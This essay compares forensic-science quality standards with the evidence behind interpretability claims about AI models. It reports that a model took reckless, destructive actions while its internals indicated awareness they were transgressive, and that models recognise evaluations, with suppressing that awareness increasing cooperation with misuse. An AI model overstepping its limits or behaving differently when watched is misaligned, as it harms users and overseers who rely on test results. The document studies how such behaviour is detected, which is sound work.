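# Forensic Science Standards as a Model for Interpretability Protocols

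## Why compare interpretability tools with forensic science?

Researchers use interpretability tools to find out what a neural network represents or computes by examining its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers set during training, and activations are the numbers the network computes for each piece of text it processes. Researchers developed these tools to understand how networks work, but AI companies now also use them as evidence when they report on whether a new model deceives people, knowingly breaks rules or behaves differently when tested.

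Forensic scientists examine traces such as fingerprints, bullets or DNA to help settle questions in legal proceedings. For much of the field's history, they gave firm conclusions in court with few agreed requirements for reaching them and little measurement of how often they were wrong. After the US National Academy of Sciences criticised much of forensic science in 2009, the field built up a system of standards committees, proficiency tests and laboratory accreditation. Interpretability has no comparable system, and researchers trying to build one can learn from what worked and what failed in forensic science.

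### What a probe, a sparse autoencoder and steering do

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word or word fragment. Researchers treat this list as a vector, written *h*, and all three tools work on it.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect one property. To detect deception, for example, the researcher runs the model on honest and deceptive statements, records the activations *h* at one layer for each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for the deceptive statements and low for the honest ones. The probe then scores new statements, and the researcher counts any score above some cut-off as a detection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early studies that tested whether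 sentence length or syntactic category could be extracted from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in *h*, but does not show whether the model uses it. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists confusing the two as the typical pitfall of probing.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to pick a property in advance. Single units inside a model often respond to several unrelated things, so inspecting them one at a time is not very informative. An SAE is a second network that rewrites *h* as a combination of units, called features, from a much larger stock, of which only a few are active at once. In the basic version, training minimises

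‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

where *ĥ* is the SAE's reconstruction of *h* and *fᵢ* is the activity of feature *i*. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance. Someone then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label for it. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example: feature 96697, with the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It became active on words such as "dishonest" while the model was proposing to empty some files instead of deleting them. The activity is a measurement. The label is somebody's reading of it, and on that one passage "talk of dishonesty" would fit about as well.

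Activation steering changes *h* during a run instead of reading it. The researcher picks a direction *v* that seems to represent a concept, replaces *h* with *h + αv*, and observes how the output changes; a negative α suppresses the concept. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to see how the model would act when its internal representations of being tested were suppressed. According to the result quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than its test results indicate, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that recognition would also work in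 real conditions. thezvi remarks that it should not be hard to find out which is true.

### What developers have claimed from model internals

The steering result appeared in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran before release. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods, including SAE features, as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Four months later, the executive summary of a system card included a finding from a model's internals.

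That finding concerned Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June as its most capable model to date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is a claim about something close to a guilty mind, and it matters because a developer would treat a model that oversteps by mistake differently from one that represents the act as wrong and carries on. The claim takes up half a sentence of the summary, which doesn't identify the tool or give an error rate. The method is described some 155 pages later, in a part of the card on the automated monitoring of internal activations.

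The successor came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with Fable open to all users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both versions more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict, but it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. Good behaviour in a test that a model has recognised is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, so evaluators have to rely more on evidence from activations.

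*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method from the system card that Anthropic used to score Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge, which cheema takes to be another AI model, scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means that the readouts show no sign of the state in question. Scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak or that the state has no connection to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readouts link the state to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

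This is much more informative than the half-sentence from June. It gives the cut-off and explains what a score above it is supposed to mean. But the scale doesn't show how often the procedure would give a 6 to a transcript in which the model had no such suspicion, or had one that changed nothing. cheema also complains that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave even the prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness alters behaviour.

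Figures are also hard to compare over time. *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the unofficial summary, gives a figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview, the model of April 2026. That figure and the 43% from November come from the same company in the same year, under nominally the same heading, but they count different things. The 29% counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, while the 43% counts those in which the readouts connected that thought to something the model did. The November criterion is stricter and would presumably have given a figure below 29% in April.

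Anthropic's researchers do sometimes check one tool against another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that turns an activation into a written description and then tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers used it in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases in which, on their reading, the model believed it was in a test without saying so. The tool's training explicitly rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but not descriptions that are faithful to the model. The researchers therefore presented their findings as case studies and corroborated them by independent means, such as other interpretability techniques and variations of the prompt. This is careful work, but the team itself decides which second method to use and how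 much agreement is enough.

### What is missing behind such claims

Lan and colleagues write that the field "has yet to establish a standardized system to audit experiments". Their opening example is two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour until a third reconciled them. They do not fault the field for lacking a system, because they think a young discipline benefits from starting out free-form. They want any future guidelines to be minimal, because passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is, and they advise against relying on an audit system before it has been tested in practice.

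The gap had not closed by November 2026, when Barez and colleagues described the standards of interpretability as "still evolving". They proposed an evaluation framework with five dimensions and a protocol that combines them, but nobody is obliged to follow a proposal in a survey article. The two papers also share several authors, including Barez, Lan and Oozeer, so they should count for somewhat less than two independent sources.

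The lack of error rates is evident in papers on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a method for calculating how strong a claim a given set of adversarial tests can support. It lists interpretability findings among the evidence cited in safety cases "without comparable statistical treatment", and leaves this calculation to future work because each type of evidence would need its own model of how it arises. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts interpretability analysis as a type of evidence and asks that evidence meet criteria such as independence, coverage and reproducibility. These criteria are sensible, but an assessor checking the reproducibility of a deception probe would still have to decide how many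 teams must repeat the analysis, on what data, and how closely their results must agree.

There is also no recognised qualification for the people who do interpretability work. Lan and colleagues note that the field lacks certification procedures, and that while leading groups check their own studies rigorously, the wider research community has no such assurance. A developer can assign anyone to read a model's activations and can report the conclusion in any words it chooses.

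### Why forensic science is a natural comparison

Lan and colleagues point to written rules for evidence in three other fields: minimum reporting requirements for gene-expression experiments, a scheme for grading the certainty of medical studies, and coding rules for safety-critical software. All three are useful models, but they deal with published research or engineering practice, whereas the claim that Mythos 5 knew it was overstepping is a specialist's conclusion about one case, given to people who must act on it.

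A fingerprint examiner compares a smudged mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print and reports that the two came from the same finger, that they did not, or that the mark is not good enough to tell. Jurors can look at both images, but they cannot judge whether the agreement between them is sufficient. They have to decide how far to trust the examiner, and someone may go to prison as a result. In interpretability, a record of activations takes the place of the mark, and the developer's own research team takes the place of the examiner. The person deciding how far to trust the team may be the executive who approves a release, or a customer or regulator who reads the system card. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the examination, because developers such as Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private.

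In both fields, the right answer is also normally unknown in a given case. If investigators already knew who had left a mark, they would not need the comparison. The only way to learn how far to trust the method is to test it on other cases where the answer is known.

US courts have a way to raise this problem with expert witnesses. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a dispute over whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court held that federal judges must ensure scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. The Court suggested that judges consider whether the technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, "the existence and maintenance of standards controlling the technique's operation", and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. It meant the list as a flexible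 guide, and judges have applied it with varying strictness. Judges don't screen system cards, but we can still ask what standards controlled the process that produced the 43% figure. Anthropic devised the scale, applied it to its own model and chose what to report, and no outside standard controlled any of those steps.

Forensic science has a quality system with four parts that are easy to confuse. A written standard is a published document that states requirements, usually with the word "shall", so that an outsider can check whether a laboratory has met them. In validation, analysts try a method on cases with known answers before using it in casework, to learn how often and under what conditions it errs. A proficiency test checks whether a particular examiner or laboratory can apply the method correctly to samples whose answers the organiser knows. Accreditation is a formal finding by an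 outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out named tests. These bodies usually assess crime laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories.

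## What did the 2009 report find, and what was built in response?

In early 2009, only a few US states required crime laboratories to meet high standards of quality assurance or required their staff to hold a professional certificate. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a National Academies report that Congress had requested, described the consequences. A federal appeals judge and a biostatistician chaired the National Research Council committee that wrote it, and the members included laboratory directors, medical examiners, lawyers and chemists.

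### What the committee found

According to the National Academies' news release for the report, *'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul* (2009), federal, state and local laboratories differed widely in funding, instruments, trained staff and oversight. Many lacked money and staff, which added to their backlogs. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, said this fragmentation made the quality of forensic evidence, and experts' interpretation of it, more likely to vary unpredictably between jurisdictions.

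The committee's most damaging finding was that researchers had not rigorously shown that any forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis could link evidence to one specific person or source consistently and with high certainty. Researchers had studied how much DNA varies between people, so a DNA examiner could estimate the chance that a declared match was wrong. Nobody had done comparable studies of large populations for fingerprints or toolmarks, so an examiner who found that two fingerprints agreed could not say how many other fingers would have agreed just as well.

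The committee also rejected claims that fingerprint analysis had an error rate of zero. Even if every finger is unique, two people's prints can look similar enough for an examiner to confuse them. Interpretability has the same problem, since a model may well represent deception somewhere in its activations, but a particular probe may still miss it or flag it where there is none.

Examiners' judgement was a further source of error. In one study, fingerprint examiners sometimes changed their conclusions when they saw the same evidence again in a different context. Expert witnesses also used terms such as "match" and "consistent with" without an agreed meaning, and often failed to acknowledge uncertainty.

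The committee took no position on whether courts should admit particular kinds of evidence or reopen old cases, but it concluded that courts could not fix the field's problems. Federal judges had had the *Daubert* criteria for sixteen years, but they rule on one case at a time and on what the two sides present, so nobody in the courtroom is responsible for finding out whether a whole discipline works.

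### What became of the recommendations

The committee wanted Congress to create a National Institute of Forensic Science, which would lead research, set and enforce standards for laboratories and examiners, and oversee education. It decided against giving these tasks to an existing agency because it thought some federal bodies were "too wedded to the current forensic science community" and that existing agencies had failed to pursue strong research into whether forensic methods were reliable. Congress never created the institute.

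The committee also wanted every laboratory to be accredited and every examiner to be certified. Certification would require written examinations, supervised practice, proficiency tests and adherence to a code of ethics. Congress made neither accreditation nor certification compulsory nationwide, but some states went further. Texas, for example, requires accreditation for laboratories whose analyses are presented in its criminal courts, and since 2019 it has required forensic analysts to be licensed.

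Police departments and prosecutors' offices ran many of the laboratories. The committee wanted public laboratories to be independent of them, or at least autonomous within them, so that they could set their own budgets and resist pressure from people whose job was to secure convictions. Washington, DC, took its crime laboratory out of the police department in 2012, and Houston did the same in 2014, but most public laboratories still belong to law enforcement agencies. Interpretability teams at AI companies similarly work for organizations that have an interest in their results.

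The report also recommended that examiners state how uncertain each result is. Sixteen years later, Cole and Sola (2025), in *First impressions matter*, found that statistical reasoning had had little impact on fingerprint work. Most accounts had blamed reluctant examiners and indifferent courts. Cole and Sola interviewed experts and also found practical obstacles. Examiners need software that ordinary users can operate and that somebody maintains, and developers need large data sets and paying customers. The UK's Forensic Science Service had begun marketing a statistical tool for fingerprints by the early 2000s, but the tool disappeared when the service ran out of money and closed. The US military's forensic laboratory later gave away a program called FRStat, which was apparently less sophisticated mathematically but had a usable interface. If a standard required interpretability teams to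 report error rates, somebody would probably have to supply the software and test data too.

In 2013, the Justice Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, set up the National Commission on Forensic Science, the closest thing to a national policy body. Its scientists, judges, lawyers and laboratory directors advised the Attorney General on policy for federal laboratories and prosecutors, but they had no authority over the state and local laboratories that do most casework. In 2015, acting on the Commission's advice, the Justice Department announced that it would require its own laboratories to be accredited within five years. Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the Commission's charter expire in April 2017, and the department continued working on forensic policy internally.

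### OSAC and the Academy Standards Board

NIST and the Justice Department also created the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) in 2014, and it has lasted much longer. Stolorow, Desiderio and colleagues write in *Standards in the OSAC Registry* that the two agencies wanted OSAC to facilitate the development of high-quality standards and encourage forensic scientists to implement them. This mission is narrower than the one the 2009 committee intended for its institute. OSAC has no enforcement powers, and NIST, which runs it, describes itself as a non-regulatory agency in its *OSAC Registry Implementation Survey* (2023). The committee had also wanted a new, independent body, but OSAC's founders were two existing agencies, one of which prosecutes federal crimes.

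OSAC also cannot publish formal national standards. In the United States, private organisations write most of these, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that follow its rules on openness and consensus. OSAC is not a recognised standards developer, as *Methodological support for forensic science in the USA and Ukraine* points out, so it passes its drafts to organisations that are. ASTM International, which writes standards for many industries, takes some of the drafts. In 2015, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences founded the Academy Standards Board, an ANSI-accredited developer that works only on forensic science.

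Within OSAC, subcommittees for disciplines such as firearms or seized drugs draft and review documents. Each scientific area committee oversees several subcommittees, and the Forensic Science Standards Board sets policy for the whole organisation. OSAC lists the documents it endorses on a public Registry. By 2023, it had more than 800 members and affiliates, including statisticians and lawyers as well as forensic scientists.

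### How one standard reached the Registry

An analyst may compare textile fibres found on a victim's clothing with fibres from a suspect's jumper. OSAC's draft guide to this work is numbered OSAC 2022-S-0019, which suggests it entered the system in 2022. It falls under the trace materials subcommittee, which also covers paint, glass and soil.

A draft standard goes through technical review and public comment before it leaves OSAC. Until October 2020, according to NIST's *Changes to OSAC's Structure and Processes*, the final technical review took place only after an outside developer had published the standard, so reviewers who found a fault were objecting to a finished document. NIST moved the review earlier, and panels of scientific and technical experts now examine many drafts before an outside developer receives them. Anyone may comment at this stage on the wording or on whether the draft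 is ready to leave OSAC.

Since 2020, a draft that passes has gone onto the Registry as an "OSAC Proposed Standard", which laboratories can adopt while the formal process continues. The fibre guide was listed this way while ASTM worked on its own version. ASTM also invites public comment, through ANSI. NIST's *Standards Open for Comment* explains that since 2022 OSAC has accepted the developer's comment period instead of holding a second one itself for published standards. People no longer have to comment twice, and their comments arrive while the developer can still change the text.

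ASTM published its version as E3404-25, which NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2025) for December listed among recent publications. OSAC then had to approve the published text. E3404-25 replaced the draft on the Registry on 7 July 2026, according to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026) for that month. The whole process took about four years, including at least seven months after ASTM had finished.

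Other documents have moved at very different speeds. OSAC numbered a draft on training firearms examiners in 2021, the Academy Standards Board published it in 2025, and the published version had reached NIST's *OSAC Registry* by late November 2026. A draft on validating methods of DNA extraction, numbered in 2022, did not appear on the Registry until August 2026, when it was still a proposed standard. But a guide to examining soils under the microscope, numbered in 2025, was on the Registry as a draft by that October.

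OSAC rejects some documents. NIST's *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2026), the agenda for the board's August meeting, lists five published standards that did not pass. One was the 2025 edition of ASTM's guide to sampling seized drugs. An earlier edition had been among the most widely used documents on the Registry. Of the 150 organisations that had reported to OSAC by January 2024, 91 had adopted it.

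### The reform of October 2025

Until October 2025, the Forensic Science Standards Board had to approve every standard before it went onto the Registry. Under the changes described in NIST's *OSAC Redefines Structure, Authorities, and Processes for Greater Impact*, the area committees now give final approval to standards that outside developers have published, and a new Standards Review Panel gives final approval to OSAC's own drafts. The panel has nine voting members: a chair, four researchers or practitioners, and experts in human factors (the study of how people make errors), law, quality assurance and statistics. NIST expects a fixed panel to be more consistent and efficient, and the board has been preparing a scoring rubric so that all reviewers assess documents the same way.

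NIST also closed OSAC's separate task groups for quality and statistics. It gave each area committee four more voting members, with expertise in human factors, law, quality and statistics. It also set up informal "communities of practice" for continued discussion of quality and statistics. The task groups for human factors, law and terminology remain.

This could weaken or strengthen the statisticians' influence. They now vote in every area committee, including on the approval of published standards, but members from the forensic disciplines outnumber them in each one, and they no longer have a formal group in which to agree on a common objection. NIST had made a similar change in 2020, when it dissolved its advisory committees on law, human factors, quality and statistics and moved their members into the subcommittees. Anyone designing a standards body for interpretability would also have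 to decide where to put people who know how to measure error but do not build the tools.

NIST cut the number of subcommittees from 22 to 19 by closing those for fire and explosion investigation, speaker recognition and forensic odontology (the study of dental evidence). The Registry can still include standards that outside developers write in these areas.

An eighth area committee, for emerging technologies, is the part of the reform closest to interpretability's needs. A new topic starts there in a task group, and OSAC can later move it to one of the seven older committees, keep it in the task group longer, or drop it. People can therefore work on a method before anyone has to decide whether it is ready for a standard. NIST planned to develop the committee during the 2026 fiscal year, and the board put "Emerging Technologies and AI" on the draft agenda for its September 2026 meeting, so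 there is little to judge the committee by yet.

### How large the Registry is, and who uses it

The OSAC Registry contained 37 standards when NIST relaunched OSAC in 2020, six years after its creation, according to a NIST press release that Lab Manager republished. The next two counts below come from *OSAC Registry Implementation Survey* (Getz, 2022) and CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, and the rest come from NIST's lists and bulletins.

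| Date | Standards on the Registry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 37 | Lab Manager |
| March 2021 | 46 | Getz |
| June 2022 | 95 | CSAFE |
| January 2024 | 178 | NIST |
| November 2024 | 211 | NIST |
| February 2025 | 225 | NIST |
| December 2025 | 245 | NIST |
| August 2026 | 253 | NIST |
| September 2026 | 262 | NIST |

The Registry grew much faster after 2020, when OSAC began to list its own drafts. These made up 73 of the 225 entries in February 2025. The 2025 reform has not visibly changed the pace so far. The Registry grew by about two standards a month both in the ten months to December 2025 and in the nine months after that.

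The total includes documents that few people would call standards, because NIST's *OSAC Forensic Science Standards Library* applies the word to guides, best practice recommendations and vocabularies as well as test methods. Of the 14 documents OSAC added in September 2026, five dealt with training and one was a list of terms and definitions. The total rose by only nine that month because five of the 14 replaced earlier OSAC drafts.

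Adoption is voluntary, and NIST's *Forensic Science Service Providers* says laboratories may adopt whole standards or only the parts that suit them. NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* for September 2026 reports that more than 290 providers have joined its list of adopters, up from 150 in January 2024 and 226 in February 2025. NIST counts more than 420 publicly funded crime laboratories in the country and thousands of smaller providers, such as police units that only examine fingerprints or phones. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, about 12% of providers at most have reported adopting any standards. In 2025, when the list had just over 245 providers, NIST's *OSAC Registry Implementation Open Enrollment* called that "only a small fraction" of the providers to which the standards apply.

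The figure is a poor measure of actual practice. Laboratories report on themselves, and a provider can participate after partly adopting a single standard. NIST asks for a separate survey from each location, so one state laboratory system with several sites can add several to the total. But NIST believes many laboratories use the standards without telling OSAC. Reported use also drops whenever a new edition replaces an old one, because few laboratories update their surveys.

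By January 2024, providers on the list had fully or partly adopted an average of about 15 of the 178 standards. No laboratory would need all 178, since many cover disciplines it does not practise. ISO/IEC 17025 was one of the most widely adopted, with 93 of the 150 providers. Laboratories usually have to meet that standard for accreditation anyway, so its adoption count is weak evidence of what OSAC has changed.

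Texas publishes more detail. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* records that state laboratories partly adopted an ASTM standard on quality assurance for chemical analysis in December 2024. It lists the numbers of the three provisions they left out and says they expected to need more than six months to complete the work. An AI developer that followed only part of an interpretability protocol could easily publish the same kind of list, so that readers of its system card would know which requirements it had skipped.

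US laboratories can also consider ISO 21043, a new set of international standards that covers the forensic process from the scene to the courtroom. It has five parts: vocabulary; the recognition, recording, collection, transport and storage of items; analysis; interpretation; and reporting. Early in 2026, NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* offered state and local providers a limited number of free copies of the parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting. ASTM has also given the public free access to its forensic standards. Free access makes standards easier for laboratories to adopt and for outsiders to check.

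### What this timetable means for interpretability

The United States took five years after the 2009 report to set up OSAC, and another six to get 37 standards onto the Registry. Interpretability tools change much faster. An interpretability standard begun in 2022, when the fibre guide got its number, would have predated the wide use of SAEs on language models, which began in 2023. In the months when the finished fibre guide waited for OSAC's approval, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

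Some of the delay comes from the way OSAC works with outside standards developers, which interpretability researchers need not copy. A single organisation could run the technical review and public comment once and publish the result itself, avoiding the back and forth between OSAC and ASTM that held up the fibre guide. OSAC got its draft soils guide onto the Registry within the year shown in the guide's number. Publishing a provisional version that teams can use, then revising it when they report problems, is probably the better approach. AI developers would still release several models before the provisional version came out.

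A standard that takes a year to write therefore has to cover what will still matter a year later. A requirement to validate a tool and report its false alarm rate would apply to a probe, an SAE feature or a tool nobody has invented yet. Requirements about a particular architecture or layer would go out of date quickly, so they belong in short supplements with their own expiry dates. OSAC reviews Registry entries after five years and can extend them for another three, whereas a supplement on SAEs might need review every six months.

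Frequent expiry dates would require people to be available to do a lot of work. ASTM's standard on assessing uncertainty in the analysis of seized drugs expired in 2020, but the notice opening work on a replacement did not appear until 31 July 2026, according to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* for August 2026.

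## Can a laboratory meet a written standard without showing that its method works?

A forensic standard improves casework only if meeting it makes a laboratory do something it might otherwise have skipped. Counting the standards on the OSAC Registry, or the laboratories that have adopted them, cannot show whether this happens. Someone has to read the requirements and work out the least a laboratory could do to meet them. One group of researchers did this in 2020 for two bloodstain standards, and another did it in 2026 for a DNA software standard. Both groups concluded that a laboratory could comply without establishing when its method can be trusted.

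### The dispute over "vacuous" standards

Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan (2020), in *Vacuous standards*, argued that some of the standards OSAC had drafted were weak enough to do harm. By "vacuous" they meant standards with few, vague requirements, which a laboratory can meet with little effort and still produce scientifically invalid results. Under the *Daubert* criteria, judges can count the existence of standards in a technique's favour, and they worried that a judge who hears that a laboratory followed a published standard might not read it. They therefore thought it better to have no standard than a vacuous one.

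Both of their examples came from bloodstain pattern analysis, in which examiners use the shape and position of stains to infer where blood came from and whether, for example, it dripped from a wound or flew off a knife. OSAC wrote the first drafts of the standards, and the Academy Standards Board (also called the AAFS Standards Board, after the American Academy of Forensic Sciences) published them in 2019.

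ANSI/ASB 030, on quality assurance, requires a laboratory to have a series of written procedures but leaves almost all of their content to the laboratory, so a laboratory with bad procedures could comply by writing them down. The three authors considered ANSI/ASB 072, on validation, the worse of the two because a laboratory can cite it as proof of having tested its method. It lets each laboratory choose most of the test procedure and the measures of performance. Even its requirement to validate a procedure before using it has exceptions.

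Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan wrote that such standards "appear to be designed" to let poor practice continue, and that they would have the same effect even if nobody intended it. The three show what the wording permits but give no evidence about the drafters' motives, so they support only the second claim. They also acknowledged that the two standards were not a representative sample. They chose them because OSAC was asking for comments on whether to add them to the Registry.

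Mohammed, McKiel and colleagues responded in the same journal in 2021. According to the critics' rejoinder, they described how the Academy Standards Board develops a document it receives from OSAC, and argued that the consensus process "results in more robust, useful, and perhaps even more scientifically advanced standards". When the Board announced a later standard, in a notice that Forensic Magazine published as *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard*, it stressed that its process includes the views of forensic scientists, the legal community, academics and manufacturers. That range of views is a reasonable argument for consensus, since a lawyer or a statistician may well notice a problem that a committee of practitioners has missed.

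The three critics and eight co-signatories replied in *Reply to Response to Vacuous standards* (Morrison, Neumann and colleagues, 2021). They objected that the response had explained a procedure without defending the content of the two standards. They also thought it reversed cause and effect. In their view, experts ought to agree on a method because tests have shown that it performs well, so their agreement cannot replace the tests. Some readers had complained that the first paper attacked OSAC, or that the critics should have raised their concerns internally. The critics answered that they supported OSAC's goal and that courts needed to know about the problem.

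The rejoinder includes an example from *Daubert* itself, in which the Supreme Court named standards as a sign of reliability and indirectly cited one for identifying speakers partly from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. Morrison and colleagues consider that standard vacuous too, because it looked detailed but was vague at the crucial steps. They reported in 2021 that the technique had not survived a *Daubert* challenge in any reported case since a federal court in Texas excluded it in 2003.

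The critics are right that a fair process can still produce a standard with no meaningful requirements. But an open process leaves a record of who objected and how they were answered. For the DNA standard discussed below, that record shows how its weak requirements came to be adopted.

### Eight requirements for a validation standard

*Vacuous standards* also sets out what a standard on validation ought to contain. The authors drew on official guidance from England and Wales and from Australia and New Zealand, and on a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In plain words, their requirements are:

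1. The laboratory must validate a method before using it to produce results that may go to court.
2. It must validate the method as a whole. Testing the components separately is not enough.
3. The test data must reflect the conditions of the case at hand. The laboratory can test a range of conditions in advance and check that each new case falls within it, or run a new study for the case.
4. There must be enough test trials to support the performance that the laboratory claims.
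5. If results depend on the individual practitioner, the laboratory must validate that person's use of the method.
6. If anyone who follows the protocol would get the same result, the laboratory must test whether the practitioner can follow it.
7. The practitioner must have no way of knowing or guessing the right answer to any trial except by using the method, and must not know how many trials have each answer.
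8. The laboratory must set the pass mark before the study, and the practitioner should not know it.

The paper illustrates the fourth requirement with a method that gives 100 false positives in 1,000 truly negative trials. A laboratory could reasonably estimate the method's false-positive rate at about 10%. One false positive in ten such trials gives the same percentage but does not justify the same claim. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates compatible with the result, runs from about 8% to 12% for the 1,000 trials and from under 1% to about 45% for the ten.

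The authors say that ANSI/ASB 072 contains none of the eight requirements. They call the list essential but not exhaustive and expect a standard for a particular discipline to be more concrete. None of the requirements depends on the kind of evidence, so they would apply to interpretability probes as well as to bloodstain analysis.

### What DNA-mixture software calculates

DNA analysis was the only discipline the 2009 committee trusted to link evidence to a particular person. But a swab from a shoe or a door handle often contains DNA from several people, which is much harder to interpret than DNA from one. Laboratories count how many times a short sequence repeats at certain places on the genome, called markers, where the number varies between people. Each person has two versions, or alleles, at each marker. In a mixture, the alleles of several people overlap, and the alleles of someone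 who left very little DNA may not show up.

US laboratories increasingly use probabilistic genotyping software for such samples. An analyst enters the data from the crime-scene sample, the profile of a suspect and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software returns a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) / P(data | an unknown person contributed instead)

Suppose the sample is a mixture from two people. The software calculates a probability of 0.08 for data like these if the suspect and one unknown person contributed, and 0.0004 if two unknown people did. The likelihood ratio is 0.08 / 0.0004 = 200, so the data are 200 times as probable if the suspect contributed. The odds that he contributed also depend on the odds before the test, so they aren't necessarily 200 to 1. If he had been one of 1,001 equally likely people, the odds before the test were 1 to 1,000.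 Multiplying by 200 gives 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%.

A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect's DNA is not in the sample. The software therefore gives a false positive when it returns a ratio above 1 for somebody whose DNA is absent, and a false negative when it returns a ratio below 1 for somebody whose DNA is present.

The analyst's estimate of the number of contributors can greatly change the ratio. Five people could show up to ten different alleles at a marker, but they usually share some, so the sample may look as if it came from four. If the analyst enters four, the software has to fit four profiles to DNA from five people and may rule out a true contributor.

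Because of such problems, each laboratory has to run its own validation study, in addition to the developer's, before using the software in casework. One purpose of the study is to find the software's operational range, meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown acceptable performance. Federal courts in California in 2024 and New York in 2025 excluded results from such software because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories had validated.

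### Five validation reports, read generously

The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018, 2020) sets requirements for these studies. According to its foreword, each requirement worded with "shall" "can be audited for compliance". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such an audit would establish.

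The five validation reports came from a voluntary public repository run by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. New York City's medical examiner produced two, and the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office and the Maryland State Police produced one each. The reports date from 2016 to 2024 and run to more than 280 pages. All five concern STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Its developers said in March 2025 that 91 US laboratories were using it.

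The researchers then listed every "shall" requirement that applied to a laboratory's own validation study. They looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement, generally reading ambiguous requirements as permissively as possible.

| Wording in ASB 018 | What counted as compliance |
|---|---|
| "The laboratory shall validate" the system | The laboratory had some part in conducting or reviewing the study |
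| "shall perform sufficient studies" to address variability | A test on at least two samples that captured one source of variability |
| "shall include evaluating user input parameters" | Any experiment that changed something the user enters |
| "shall base this evaluation on the intended application" | A statement that the samples suited the intended use |
| "shall not exceed the scope" of the developer's validation | Always met, because the definition of a developer's validation is broad enough to include the laboratory's own study |

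All five reports could meet ASB 018, but only Maryland's claims to comply with it. Three predate the standard, and New York's second report, from 2021, does not mention it. That four reports could meet the standard without their writers trying to suggests that it required little that laboratories were not already doing.

Laboratories are often unsure whether they meet a standard. In *DNAmix 2021*, a survey of how laboratories handle DNA mixtures, 36 of 86 laboratories said they complied with ASB 018, 6 said they did not, and 25 did not know. The rest did not use the software that the standard covers or gave inconsistent answers.

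### Where the reports fell short

Jin and colleagues next compared the reports with the standard's apparent intent for validation studies. They found gaps at every stage, from choosing what to test to writing up the results.

The most serious gap is that some laboratories tested the software as if analysts never miscounted contributors. In casework an analyst estimates the number of contributors, but the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number when they tested how well it separated contributors from non-contributors. New York and Colorado used analysts' estimates. In New York's second report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the laboratory noted that several false negatives occurred in such cases.

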